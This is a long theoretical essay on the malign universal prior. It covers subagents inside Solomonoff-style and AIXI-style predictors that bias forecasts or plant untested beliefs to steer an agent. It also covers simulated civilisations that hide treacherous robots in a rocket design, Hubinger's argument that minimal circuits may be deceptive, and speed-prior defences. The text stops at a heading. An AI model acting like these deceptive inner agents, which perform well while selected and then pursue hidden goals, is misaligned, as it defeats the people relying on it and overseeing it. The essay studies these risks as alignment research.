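The people who rely on the agent may have different standards and different evidence. When the Oracle's advice hands a farmer's planet to the aliens, the farmer asks why anybody would simulate a poor farmer's life in detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a valid point if the farmer existed. Matolcsi thinks that convincing the Oracle of the farmer's existence would not be enough. Simulating everyone on Earth still takes few resources relative to the value of a whole universe's future, so the Oracle could conclude that the farmer was in the simulation too.

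## Agents that predict their own actions

The Oracle in Matolcsi's story only makes forecasts, and other people act on them. An agent that chooses its own actions also produces part of its own history. It can take these actions as given, predict them separately from the world, or predict both together. Theorists have worked out all three designs mathematically, mainly to learn whether such agents learn, and not to study malign subagents. Some of their theorems still limit what a subagent can gain by predicting the agent's output, while others apply only to embedded prediction, in which an agent treats itself as part of the world it predicts.

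### What AIXI's inputs secure

AIXI takes its actions as given. Its mixture gives a sequence of percepts e the probability

ξ(e ‖ a) = Σ w_ν × ν(e ‖ a),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses ν, w_ν is the prior weight of each, and a is the sequence of actions. To choose an action, AIXI averages the rewards of every possible future with this mixture and assumes that it will pick the best action at each later step. Because actions are only inputs here, the subagent in the string model gains no weight when AIXI outputs s.

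AIXI's choices still determine which data it sees. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues restate a standard result that if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, its forecasts of what will happen under its own policy converge to the truth, whatever that policy is. The result doesn't cover actions the agent never tries, a gap that Leike and Hutter noted.

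Suppose AIXI earns 0.5 per step by choosing A and would earn 0.9 per step by switching to B. Hypothesis T predicts both rewards correctly. Hypothesis M contains a subagent that wants to keep AIXI from choosing B, so M makes the same predictions as T about A but predicts that all rewards will stop forever after B. If M has more than 4/9 of the weight, AIXI keeps choosing A. T and M then predict the same observations at every step, so their weights never change.

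A subagent does better to forecast a permanent disaster than a temporary one. If M predicted only one step without reward, and AIXI discounted the future by 1 per cent per step, trying B would be worthwhile unless M had more than about 98.8 per cent of the weight.

Because AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as inputs, the action under consideration can change their forecasts but not their weights. Each hypothesis also receives a full record of AIXI's past actions, which a subagent could use to predict AIXI's next action and adapt its forecasts.

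### When the error bound lapses

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Xu's post that enough data removes malign influence. His review of the post relies on the error bound, which holds even in worlds that a subagent's own program describes very briefly. He adds that nobody can tell how much data is enough, because the bound contains a constant that no program can compute.

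The guarantee assumes that some program generates the data. No program computes the universal mixture exactly, so the guarantee doesn't extend to worlds whose events depend on the mixture's forecasts. In one of Wentworth's examples, the world contains a copy of the predictor, which computes the original's forecast, and the opposite then happens. The predictor is wrong every time, so it does worse than random guessing.

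A subagent has more opportunities to gain weight when forecasts can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a bank's customers withdraw their money whenever the predictor puts the chance of a bank run above one half. T gives a run a probability of 10 per cent, and M gives it 90 per cent. If M starts with 60 per cent of the weight, the forecast is 58 per cent, a run occurs, and M's share rises to 93 per cent. If M starts with 40 per cent, the forecast is 42 per cent, no run occurs, and M's share falls to about 7 per cent. Events confirm whichever hypothesis started with more weight, so a subagent that is ahead can cause a run and gain weight from it.

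The convergence result holds for any policy if the true environment is in the hypothesis class, so Wentworth is too broad in also listing AIXI as an exception on the grounds that its future data depend on its present actions. The guarantee does fail for AIXI's forecasts about actions it doesn't take, and in worlds that contain a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that such worlds are missing from AIXI's hypothesis class because AIXI's behaviour is harder to compute than any hypothesis in it.

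Wentworth concludes that malign influence depends on the predictor's surroundings as well as on which programs its prior includes. Theorists already knew that Solomonoff induction works poorly in worlds that contain the predictor. Wentworth therefore expects that solving this more general problem will also solve the problem of malign subagents.

Christiano replied that subagents can save their false forecasts for important decisions that get no feedback. He suspected that an agent using a reflective oracle, a device designed for worlds that contain the predictor, would have the same problem. Someone who only reasons mathematically about the universal prior might have it too, even in a world that a program can generate.

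He agreed that the problem would be unimportant if feedback came on every important decision, early enough to recover from mistakes. He also doubted it would matter much in realistic cases, because it arises when an agent is much weaker than the agents inside its prior, which is a situation to avoid for other reasons.

Wentworth accepted the point about feedback but put it in terms of information. To train away a subagent's influence, people need examples for which they know the right answer. If a subagent can recognise a class of questions whose answers people can't check, they can't build that training set. What choice B would lead to is one such question, because AIXI would have to try B to find out.

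### One mixture for actions and percepts

Wentworth hoped that a better theory of agents inside their worlds would remove the problem. Four designs give the agent a model of itself. Wyeth and Hutter proposed joint AIXI, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, and Wyeth (2025) proposed self-reflective AIXI in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* introduced the fourth design, embedded Bayesian agents.

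| Agent | What it predicts | Does the action under consideration shift the weights of possible worlds? | How it plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts, given actions | No | Chooses all future actions |
| Joint AIXI | Actions and percepts together | Yes | Chooses all future actions |
| Self-AIXI | Actions and percepts separately | No | Chooses one action, predicts the rest |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Actions and percepts together | Yes | Chooses one action, predicts the rest |
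| Embedded Bayesian agent | Actions and percepts together | Yes | Either way |

Joint AIXI conditions on the action it is considering but, as Wyeth and Hutter note, not on later actions it intends to take. In the string model, an early percept that distinguishes M from T would therefore protect joint AIXI.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on a very simple world, in which the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and then sees the same bit. AIXI's mixture includes this world as a hypothesis with a fixed weight, so it never gives the whole sequence of percepts a probability below that weight. But for some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the percepts falls towards zero. No program can generate such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as an adversary's choice because joint AIXI, like AIXI, lies outside its own hypothesis class, and they don't know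 whether it would ever choose such a sequence.

Their positive theorem concerns a rescaled version of the mixture. The ordinary universal prior loses some probability to programs that stop printing, and rescaling makes the probabilities of the next symbol add up to one. With the rescaled mixture, the agent's probability for the correct next percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether this also holds for environments that involve chance is an open question.

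Both theorems are about embedded prediction in general, but the positive one also applies when the mixture contains malign hypotheses. In a deterministic world, subagents that promise immediate rewards can't mislead the rescaled agent forever. The theorem gives no bound on how long they can mislead it, and has no equivalent of Solomonoff's limit of one mistake per bit of program.

A joint mixture can also favour a hypothesis that predicts the agent well and the world badly. Suppose one hypothesis gives each of the agent's actual actions a probability of 0.99 and each actual percept only 0.6. Each step multiplies its weight by 0.594, before rescaling. A second hypothesis gives each actual percept a probability of 1 and each action 0.5, so each step multiplies its weight by 0.5. After 100 steps, the ratio of the first hypothesis's weight to the second's has grown by a factor of about 30 million.

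A third hypothesis could combine the first one's forecasts of the actions with the second one's forecasts of the percepts, and would overtake both once its better predictions made up for its extra length. The copycat in the string model worked this way. But a hypothesis in the ordinary class can't always be split into two parts that also belong to the class. These hypotheses are programs that approximate probabilities from below, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that the conditional probabilities derived from them may not allow such an approximation.

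### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether a given program outputs a 1 with probability greater than q, even if the program itself consults the device. A program could use the oracle to check whether its own output will probably be a 1, then output the opposite. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random when the true probability is exactly q. The program then outputs a 1 half the time, and either answer is acceptable.

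Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that such oracles exist as mathematical objects. Jan Leike and colleagues later showed that a program can approximate some of them by making guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, although the program can never indicate that they have settled.

If the hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle, an agent that predicts and plans with their mixture is also such a program. Its hypothesis class therefore includes worlds that contain the agent or copies of it, and the convergence results apply to those worlds. In Wentworth's contrary world, the predictor would learn to give each bit a probability of one half, and random guessing would no longer outperform it.

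The oracle may also help subagents. A subagent could ask it what the outer agent will output instead of simulating the outer agent, which caused an endless regress in the string model. But every string would still be self-fulfilling, and different reflective oracles can resolve such situations differently. Wyeth makes a related point about games between copies of an agent, for which he would want a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle.

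### Self-AIXI and distrust of oneself

Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI to replace most of AIXI's planning with learning. It maintains a mixture over environments, which it updates only on percepts, and a mixture over its own possible policies, which it updates only on actions. At each step it picks the action with the best expected result, assuming it will then act as the policy mixture predicts. Each choice improves a little on the predicted behaviour, and updating the policy mixture on these choices carries the improvements into later predictions.

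The main theorem is that, by the mixture's estimate, the expected difference in future reward between Self-AIXI's policy and the best policy shrinks to zero. The theorem assumes that Self-AIXI's policy is among the policies the agent considers. Catt and colleagues didn't construct a class of policies with this property, but later work shows that reflective oracles supply one. The theorem also assumes that the policy is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that an untried action doesn't make the agent's predicted later behaviour much worse. Catt and colleagues expected this to hold except in exotic cases, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures.

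Wyeth illustrates the second assumption with an agent that wants to reach another island. The agent is a strong swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. AIXI jumps in because it plans both the jump and the swim. Self-AIXI plans only the jump and predicts whether it will then swim. If staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0, it stays on the shore whenever it thinks it is more likely to sink than to swim, so it never finds out that it would have swum.

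Predicting Self-AIXI's next output doesn't change the weights of its environments, so a subagent gains nothing directly from the string bet. But the policy mixture is also made of programs, which could contain subagents. For example, one of them could keep the agent out of the water by predicting that it would sink. The subagent would keep its weight because the agent would never test the prediction. AIXI can't be influenced this way because it doesn't use predictions of its own behaviour. Catt and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out for Self-AIXI, because it assumes that the agent doesn't distrust itself in this way.

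### Self-reflective AIXI and the size of the bet

Self-reflective AIXI uses a single mixture over actions and percepts, made up of programs with a reflective oracle. It chooses the action that maximises

E[discounted future rewards | history, action],

so it evaluates by conditioning, and it predicts its later actions instead of planning them. Wyeth chose this design so that the agent could learn that it won't always be in control. His example is a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation sometimes flips bits in its processor. AIXI would keep entering the worst rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves in those rooms.

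The agent's forecasts converge on the path it takes because its hypothesis class contains its world. Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but he has since marked the theorem as broken. These results concern embedded prediction in general.

In the same post, Wyeth makes an observation that bears more directly on subagents. He compares the joint mixture with a product of two separate mixtures like Self-AIXI's, giving both access to a reflective oracle. He shows that the probabilities they assign to any history agree up to a constant factor. Their forecasts of the next percept therefore also differ by at most a fixed factor K, which depends on how the mixtures are set up but not on the history or on the hypothesis making a bet.

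Wyeth doesn't relate K to subagents, but K limits how much a subagent can gain by predicting the agent's output. Nobody seems to have calculated K, but if it is 2^100 and the separate mixtures give the promised reward a probability of 2^(−1000), conditioning can't raise that probability above 2^(−900), however long the string is. In the string model, conditioning raised the probability from about one in a billion to almost 1, which is possible only if K is at least about a billion.

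The limit exists because each mixture can imitate the other. The joint mixture contains hypotheses that predict the agent's actions as well as M does but place the agent in an ordinary world, so self-reflective AIXI can learn not to treat its actions as evidence. The separate environment mixture contains an environment that responds to actions exactly as the joint mixture would predict, so Self-AIXI can come to treat its actions as evidence. If K is small, the choice between intervention and conditioning therefore matters less here than the string model suggests.

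Wyeth also asks what happens when the agent reads its own source code and becomes nearly certain of what it will do. The mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent can still condition on actions it doesn't expect to take. But the probabilities of those actions could become extremely small, and he leaves the consequences as an open problem. In the string model, an agent was most easily tempted to output s when T gave s a tiny probability, so a subagent might benefit from the agent's self-knowledge.

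### Universes that contain the agent

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each hypothesis is a universe λ that gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent updates the weights on both, as joint AIXI does. The simplest version of the agent values an action a at

Q(a) = Σ w(λ | history, a) × Q_λ(a),

where Q_λ(a) is the future reward it expects in universe λ after a.

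In a deterministic universe, the agent's next action is already settled. When the agent considers an action a, it therefore rules out every universe in which it does something else, and it looks for the action that leaves the most weight on universes with high rewards. The paper describes such agents as acting as if their actions decide which universe they live in. M is a high-reward universe that remains under consideration only if the agent outputs s.

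But outputting s doesn't make M true. If the agent lives in an ordinary world, it outputs s and receives nothing. The paper's convergence theorem applies if the mixture contains a "grain of truth", meaning it gives positive weight to the true universe. That universe includes the agent and all its mistakes, and it depends on the agent's prior, because a different prior would lead to different choices. This makes a suitable prior hard to construct. The paper does so with reflective oracles and with the reflective universal inductor, which it introduces.

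The grain of truth limits how often subagents can break their promises. Suppose the true universe has weight 2^(−35), and in it the agent believes one promise after another but never receives anything. The mixture's total error can't exceed 35 bits of surprise. If the agent is 97 per cent sure of a reward each time, every disappointment adds about 5 bits, so this can happen at most six times. In the string model, the agent learned to distrust such promises as a class only if some hypothesis had predicted they would fail, and the true universe is such a hypothesis.

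This is the error bound that failed in Wentworth's examples, but it now holds for worlds that contain the predictor. It has the same weakness as before, because a subagent that promises a distant reward or asks for something irreversible may need to succeed only once.

The paper also measures how far a hypothesis departs from independence. If λ consists of a policy π and an environment ν, its degree of "functional similarity" is

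S(λ) = log₂ [w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν))].

The similarity S of a universe is the number of bits that the prior saves by describing the agent and its world together instead of separately. Suppose a universe M has a weight of 2^(−30), and its policy and environment hardly occur in any other universe. Then the policy and the environment each have a weight of about 2^(−30) too, so M has a similarity of about 30 bits. S is zero for every universe under the independent prior discussed earlier, for which conditioning and intervention agree.

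The paper proves that a universal prior over universes is never independent in this sense, so the independence assumption fails for it with or without malign subagents. On average, the agent's policy carries information about its environment, because a universe with several similar agents has a shorter description than one in which every agent is different. The theorem doesn't show how much of the dependence comes from universes like M.

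### Cooperation between copies

Two embedded agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, both receive 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other receives 0. The agents care only about the current round, so neither has a reason to build a reputation. They are identical copies but don't know it. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior.

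Cooperating is the better choice, by conditioning, when an agent thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. At first both may doubt this and defect. Matching moves are evidence that they are copies, so their confidence grows. Let m_k be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy defects in the first k rounds against an opponent who also defects. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that the agents start to cooperate after the first k rounds for which

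α > m_k / (1 + m_k),

and then never stop.

Suppose α is 10 per cent and m_k falls from 1 to about 0.53, 0.29, 0.17 and 0.11, and eventually levels off at 0.05. The agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. If α were below about 4.8 per cent, they would defect forever. The paper argues that a universal prior favours a large α, because describing two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing two different ones of similar complexity.

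The example illustrates a more general theorem about infinitely repeated games in which every agent sees all the moves. If every agent's mixture contains a grain of truth and gives every history some probability, the agents' play approaches what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds as well as it can to its own beliefs and what happens agrees with those beliefs. In classical game theory, two players who care only about the current round would both defect.

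As with the forester and the librarian, this cooperation is acausal because neither agent's move affects the other's in the same round. The result depends on the agents really being similar, which they confirm by watching each other. The subagent in M isn't a copy of the outer agent, and the outer agent has no record of the subagent's moves. The subagent's offer relies on the same rule, that an agent treats its own choice as evidence, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the subagent will keep its side of the bargain.

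An agent with AIXI's separation can reach the same outcome in a different way. In the paper, it has a hypothesis, with prior weight α, in which the environment copies whatever move it makes. The agent starts cooperating under the same condition on α, but it falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player's, and no observation contradicts this belief. Preventing actions from shifting the weights therefore doesn't rule out deals that look acausal from outside, because a hypothesis can model the correlation as cause and effect.

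### Beliefs that are never tested

Outside repeated games, the agent must also learn what rewards its actions bring, and the guarantees are much weaker. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which those policies form a subjective equilibrium. For example, an agent might always pick the worst available action because it believes every alternative leads to catastrophe. It never tries the alternatives, so it never sees evidence against this belief. The theorem shows that such beliefs exist, but not that a universal prior gives them enough weight to matter.

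A subagent would have a motive to supply such beliefs, and neither reflective oracles nor a grain of truth would expose them. This supports Christiano's suspicion that malign influence would remain even if the problem of worlds that contain the predictor were solved, and counts against Wentworth's expectation that the two problems would disappear together.

The paper suggests more active exploration as a remedy. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to the weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If the honest hypothesis about choice B has 40 per cent of the weight, the agent will probably try B within a few draws and discover that the predicted disaster doesn't happen. But the same method would lead it to try B if the disaster were real. Catt and colleagues cite a result that agents that explore enough to meet the strictest standards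 of long-run optimality are certain to die.

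## An agent that asks a simulated civilisation to design a rocket

An agent wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can study engines and orbits itself, or it can simulate an alien civilisation and ask for a design. The civilisation's members have a reason to answer well, because they want influence outside the simulation and a rocket that explodes on the launch pad gives them none. So they supply a design that reaches Neptune, but the design may also include robots that will pursue the civilisation's aims after landing.

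The example comes from *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, a short post that restates some of Christiano's ideas. ("Daemon" is another word for a malign subagent.) Unlike the people in Christiano's camera scenario, this agent deliberately asks a civilisation for help, because it expects the civilisation's design to be better than any it could produce by thinking about rockets directly.

### What each side gets

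The post turns the story into a small model. A rocket design is a string of bits. A hash function scrambles each string into another, and the only practical way to find an input with a particular kind of output is to try inputs one by one. The rocket works if the hash of its design starts with 100 zeros, and it is treacherous if the first bit of the design is a 1. Finding a working design takes about 2^100 attempts, or 40 trillion years at a billion attempts per second, but checking somebody else's design takes only one attempt.

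The civilisation knows two working designs, one honest and one treacherous. The agent knows neither, and it cares more about reaching Neptune than about avoiding treachery. Suppose a working rocket is worth 3 to the agent and treachery is worth -1, while the civilisation gains 1 from a working rocket and another 1 from treachery.

| Design the agent builds | Value to the agent | Value to the civilisation |
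|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | 3 | 1 |
| Treacherous | 2 | 2 |

The civilisation sends the treacherous design. The agent checks the hash, sees that it starts with 1, and builds the rocket anyway, because a payoff of 2 is better than nothing. In the model, both sides evaluate their choices by intervention. An agent known to reject treacherous designs might have received the honest one, since the civilisation prefers a payoff of 1 to 0.

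This is a trade because both sides do better than they would by ignoring each other. It is closer to an ordinary exchange of services than the earlier cases, in which the subagent in the string model and the simulators in Adversaria promised rewards that the agent could not verify before it acted. Here the agent receives the rocket design first, can test it, and uses it in its own world. In return, the civilisation gets whatever the robots do on Neptune. Like the forester, it will never see what it gains, so the trade works only if it cares about events outside its own world.

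The agent can see the treachery in the model, but in the story it may not know about the robots. If it would have accepted them anyway, it has only given up more than it realised. If their plans would reduce its utility by 5 rather than 1, it would have refused had it understood, and the civilisation has deceived it. The agent can easily test whether a rocket flies, but it may have no similarly easy way to test what the cargo will do in a thousand years.

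The civilisation has to predict what the agent will check and how much treachery it will tolerate, so its answer depends on who is asking, which violates the independence assumption. The choice between conditioning and intervention hardly matters, because the agent has already tested the design, so its decision to build is no further evidence that the rocket works.

### Knowledge the agent has already paid for

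The agent runs the simulation, so all the civilisation's thinking takes place on the agent's computer. If the civilisation found its two designs by trying 2^100 strings, the agent's computer ran every attempt, and both designs are somewhere in the simulation's memory. An agent that could read them would take the honest one and ignore the civilisation's message. For this reason, *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* describes it as odd that an ideal agent would do better by thinking about somebody else thinking about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly.

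The post suggests that an ideal reasoner might update on every logical fact its own computation produces, such as the hash of a particular string. Existing methods don't do this. Logical induction, for example, assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements by running a market in which programs bet on them. Some programs work out an answer before the market's prices reflect it, and at first the answer can affect those prices only through their bets.

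A commenter on the post describes an agent whose exact method takes about 2^n steps, and an opaque program that approximates the answer in n² steps with a small, unknown bias. For n = 60, that is about a billion billion steps compared with 3,600. The agent has good reason both to use the program and to treat it as hostile. The commenter suspects that the agent could extract the information in the program, but only by giving up much of the speed advantage.

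*Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, a follow-up by the same author, concludes that extraction probably doesn't work in every case. A maximally efficient agent would then contain some malign subagents and use part of its resources to defend against them. This overhead can multiply, because subagents may have subagents of their own. If security adds 10 per cent to the resources needed at each level of a ten-level hierarchy, the total rises by a factor of about 2.6.

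The follow-up argues that this needn't put the agent at a disadvantage, and compares subagents to cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but it can't then gather food, and any other creature that lived like a whale would also need defences against cancer. Likewise, a subagent that took over would have to protect itself from its own subagents.

A more pessimistic commenter suggests that an agent might accept its losses to subagents because on average it gains as much by taking over others. The values common among efficient subagents would then prevail, whatever the agent's makers had wanted. The makers might still bargain by refusing to build such an agent until they had confirmed that the subagents' values would leave them enough to make it worthwhile. The commenter calls this kind of deal "radically confusing" and doubts that humans will work it out. Another reader doubts that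 a well-constructed mind would have the problem, since the brain's visual system, for example, never seems to attempt a takeover.

### Whether the civilisation can understand its predictor

The rocket designers need some idea of who will use their work. In 2024, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist argued that civilisations inside the universal prior can't have one, because beings in a computable program can't compute the prior or simulate anyone who does. They therefore can't search other worlds for people who use it. No program can search worlds that contain uncomputable devices, and people in computable worlds can only use a substitute that resembles the prior. A civilisation could study that substitute, but its messages affect the real prior, where what it learned may not apply.

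A practical substitute is likely to differ from the universal prior by favouring fast programs, because people want answers soon. It would give little weight to a program that simulates a universe for billions of years before it prints anything useful. So nostalgebraist argues that civilisations can't understand the universal prior well enough to benefit from their influence over it, and can't influence the practical substitutes they are able to understand.

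Simulating the substitute also causes a timing problem. The substitute runs many programs, including the civilisation's own, so a civilisation that simulates the substitute also simulates a copy of itself, which runs more slowly than the original. By the time the copy reaches the moment when the predictor reads its message, that moment is long past for the original.

The main reply is that a civilisation can reason about the predictor without running it. One of ten experts advising a government can guess what officials will find persuasive without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts. Some chess programs find good moves even though they model later play as random. Another commenter imagines people in a simple, deterministic universe who send a rocket to its centre and leave a plaque recommending a cartoon. Anyone with enough computing power to simulate that universe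 up to that point will see the plaque if they read the centre, even if its makers know nothing about them.

As the plaque shows, a civilisation can know very little and still be seen, but to steer a decision it must know what the decision is. nostalgebraist answers that an approximation can change the character of a problem. For example, air moving past a wing forms a thin layer at the surface. A theory that ignores the air's viscosity misses this layer and gets the forces badly wrong, however small the viscosity is. An approximate predictor inside a civilisation's world would contain civilisations with even cruder predictors, and so on, and nobody knows where this series leads.

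Reflective oracles would remove the series by letting a world contain an exact predictor of itself. One participant in the discussion expected a civilisation with such an oracle to send only random bits, because it could see a forecast of its own message and do the opposite. Another replied that the message is random only if the civilisation resists the forecast. If there are 2^100 possible messages and only two are consistent with the forecast, the message still conveys 99 bits. The objection does rule out exact simulation, but the argument for malign subagents requires only approximate reasoning good enough to find the right decision and the right message. The discussion produced no formal model that could test this.

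### A cheaper algorithm than the predictor

A computable version of the universal prior makes the limits on a subagent easier to see. One commenter proposes giving equal weight to all programs of n bits and stopping each after T steps. This cut-off induction still favours simple explanations. If only the first L bits of a program affect what it does, the remaining n − L can take any values, so 2^(n−L) of the 2^n programs behave identically. Together they have a weight of 2^(−L).

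The predictor may run as many as 2^n programs for T steps each, while a subagent inside one of them has only T steps. With n = 100, the subagent has about one part in 10^30 of the predictor's computing time. That is too little to simulate the predictor or to succeed by using the same method on a smaller scale, so the subagent must match the best forecasts with an algorithm that needs far less computation. It has plenty of room to improve on the predictor's efficiency, because trying 2^100 programs in turn is a very inefficient way to predict. If the predictor were already as efficient as possible, no subagent could predict better than an honest hypothesis.

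The time limit rules out every civilisation that takes more than T steps to evolve and produce its forecasts. For any realistic T, it also rules out a faithful simulation of our universe. The remaining hypotheses are approximations that happen to work, and one of them might be a better induction program with its own prior. The proposer was content with this because most of science also consists of approximations, but a critic worried that the inner induction program might have goals.

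They then disagreed about the error bound, which resembles the one for the universal prior. If some program of L bits predicts the data within the time limit, the cut-off predictor's total extra error is at most about L bits of surprise. The proposer thought this made the predictor trustworthy. The critic answered that a subagent can stay within the bound and still choose when to be wrong. The critic offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of how the bound excludes such subagents, and the proposer replied by restating the bound.

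The critic seems to be right. If L is 1,000, the bound allows a hundred forecasts that each give the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand, and one such forecast may be enough to make the agent build the wrong rocket.

### Keeping the design and dropping the designer

If a subagent succeeds because it needs little computation, any computation it spends on its own goals seems wasteful. Christiano explores this idea in *Open question* using Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops. Suppose a circuit predicts a person's behaviour because it contains a subagent that realises only good predictors survive. Some gates compute the prediction, and others compute whether to predict honestly. The second group always outputs "yes" on the task at hand, so replacing it with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit that makes the same predictions and can never switch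 to dishonest ones.

In the rocket story, this means keeping the part of the civilisation that understands engines and removing the part that decides what to hide in the cargo. Christiano therefore suspects that the smallest circuit for a task contains no malign subagent. Asking about the smallest circuit covers every method of extraction, including ones nobody could discover.

He offers no proof and explains why one would be difficult. The gates that do useful work may be entangled with those that carry out the subagent's scheming. If the subagent were cryptographically scrambled, no efficient procedure could turn its circuit into a smaller, harmless one. Such a circuit might still exist, but a proof couldn't rely on an efficient procedure for constructing it.

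It is also hard to define what a circuit must contain to count as having a subagent. Suppose the task is to predict a powerful agent that makes occasional random errors. As one commenter points out, the smallest adequate circuit wouldn't memorise the errors, so it would pursue the agent's goals more effectively than the agent does.

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argues that the answer to Christiano's question may be no. He calls a system deceptive if it performs well while its makers are selecting it and then fails in a way that serves other goals. He assumes that for some set of tasks, such as classifying images from many different collections of examples, the smallest circuit searches for a good model and then runs it. He also assumes that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive model.

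Hubinger combines the tasks into one. An original task is drawn at random at the start, and the circuit then works only on that task. A circuit's expected score on the combined task equals its average score over the set, so the smallest circuit that reaches a given score is the same for both. That circuit is deceptive on the combined task because it is deceptive on one of the original tasks. Like the agent that wants a rocket, it searches for something that can do the job and uses what it finds, so it needs no hostile aims of its own.

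A commenter notes that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", or even the claim that the circuit performs a search. It shows only that the question about a set of tasks has the same answer as the question about a single task. The rest of the argument depends on the two assumptions.

Another reader challenges the first of them. People train image classifiers because they don't know how to write the finished program directly, but the smallest circuit isn't limited by what people know. It could contain the results of the search without doing the search, just as Christiano's circuit leaves out the step of deciding whether to be honest.

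Hubinger replies that storing results takes more gates as the number of tasks grows. Suppose a learning circuit has 10 million gates, and a table of ready-made answers needs 10,000 gates per task. The table is smaller for fewer than 1,000 tasks and larger for more than 1,000. He also says he would be surprised if anything beat taking repeated steps downhill to find the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The critic agrees that a table would fail at that task but expects the best solution to be a set of good heuristics, with no general search for models. Both positions are plausible, and neither side has an example of a minimal circuit for a task complicated enough to settle the disagreement.

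### Charging programs for their time

The universal prior doesn't select for small circuits or fast programs, and Christiano attributes its problem with subagents to "too much compute". The speed prior is an attempt to correct this. In the version that Xu describes in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a program of length ℓ that runs for t steps has complexity ℓ + log₂ t, so its weight is 2^(−ℓ)/t. This lowers the weight of a program that simulates a civilisation, because the civilisation must evolve, work out its physics and simulate other worlds before it makes its first useful forecast.

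The penalty for running time is small, however. A program that runs a trillion times as long as another is penalised by only about 40 more bits. In the illustration of Christiano's camera scenario, the civilisation's program was 370 bits shorter than the honest one, so it would still have more weight unless it ran about 10^111 times as long. The honest program is also slow, because it too simulates a universe. The speed prior would help more if a fast approximation could predict the camera's data using a few extra bits, since it could outweigh both programs. Xu thinks a universe with very fast inhabitants might still dominate. Kosoy expects her argument about the Holy One to apply to speed priors too.

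The review *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* reports an argument for penalising a program's average running time rather than its worst-case running time. Suppose that the hardest input takes 1,000 steps and a typical one takes 10. Under a worst-case penalty, a subagent could use 990 extra steps for scheming on a typical input without increasing the penalty. An average-case penalty would count those steps. A program with a memory can weaken even this penalty by spreading its scheming over many problems.

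The review identifies a harder problem that follows from Hubinger's argument. The fastest search for a model doesn't necessarily find the fastest model. Suppose a search can find a short but slow model after a million trials, but needs a trillion to find a fast one. A penalty on total time may then favour searching for the short model, so the speed prior may select a program that itself prefers simple models. In the rocket story, an agent in a hurry may still ask the first civilisation it finds that can design rockets. One researcher tried to model such inner searches by running many programs in turns, but the model behaved too erratically to suggest a solution.

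A commenter who found Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing still had some hope for speed penalties. If some safe search method worked as well as the unsafe ones, people who understood its advantages would trust its forecasts more. Training a system on their judgments would then encourage it to search safely inside its own computation too. It is unknown whether such a method exists.

### Reasoning about designers without running them

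In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano argues that an agent that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is doing "a terrible job" of using its resources. The agent supplies the computation that makes the hypothesis smart, and should have used it to become smarter itself. Removing the malign hypotheses doesn't help, because it leaves the agent even less capable. An agent that only bans simulated civilisations avoids the risk of treacherous robots, but it also loses its way of getting a rocket designed.

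Kosoy disagrees that the problem requires any waste. The agent uses metacosmology to infer how its attackers would behave, as the Holy One did, without literally simulating them. A few minutes of thought can be enough to draw a conclusion about a civilisation that would take a trillion years to simulate.

If Kosoy is right, limits on computation protect much less than they seem to. Cut-offs and speed penalties restrict which programs a predictor runs, but an efficient program may still conclude that slow civilisations elsewhere are simulating it. The same point helps the rocket designers against nostalgebraist's objection, since both sides can reason about each other without an exact simulation.

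Christiano accepts that the situation is better when the agent only reasons about such hypotheses. But it still seems bad to him for an agent to learn about the world by thinking about how other agents think about it, when it could learn the same lessons directly. This objection is persuasive for rockets, because an agent that understands the civilisation well enough to predict its design can study the engineering without considering the robots. The Holy One doesn't have this option, because she wants to know what the simulators will do to her, and she can't predict that without considering their goals.

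## Agents designed to refuse the exchange

The Holy One has to consider what the simulators want, but she doesn't have to give it to them. They copied her because they expected her to obey, and would have used their computing power on something else if they had expected her to ignore them. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* proposes that agents in general defend themselves this way, by refusing simulators who intervene only because intervening would work. The commenter suspects that malign priors are much more a problem of decision theory than of belief.

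The defence needs an updateless policy, a rule that the agent chooses using its prior and follows regardless of what it later observes. An agent that decides how to treat simulators only after becoming 99.9 per cent sure it is in a simulation does so too late, because refusing then seems only to bring punishment.

### Refusal as a game

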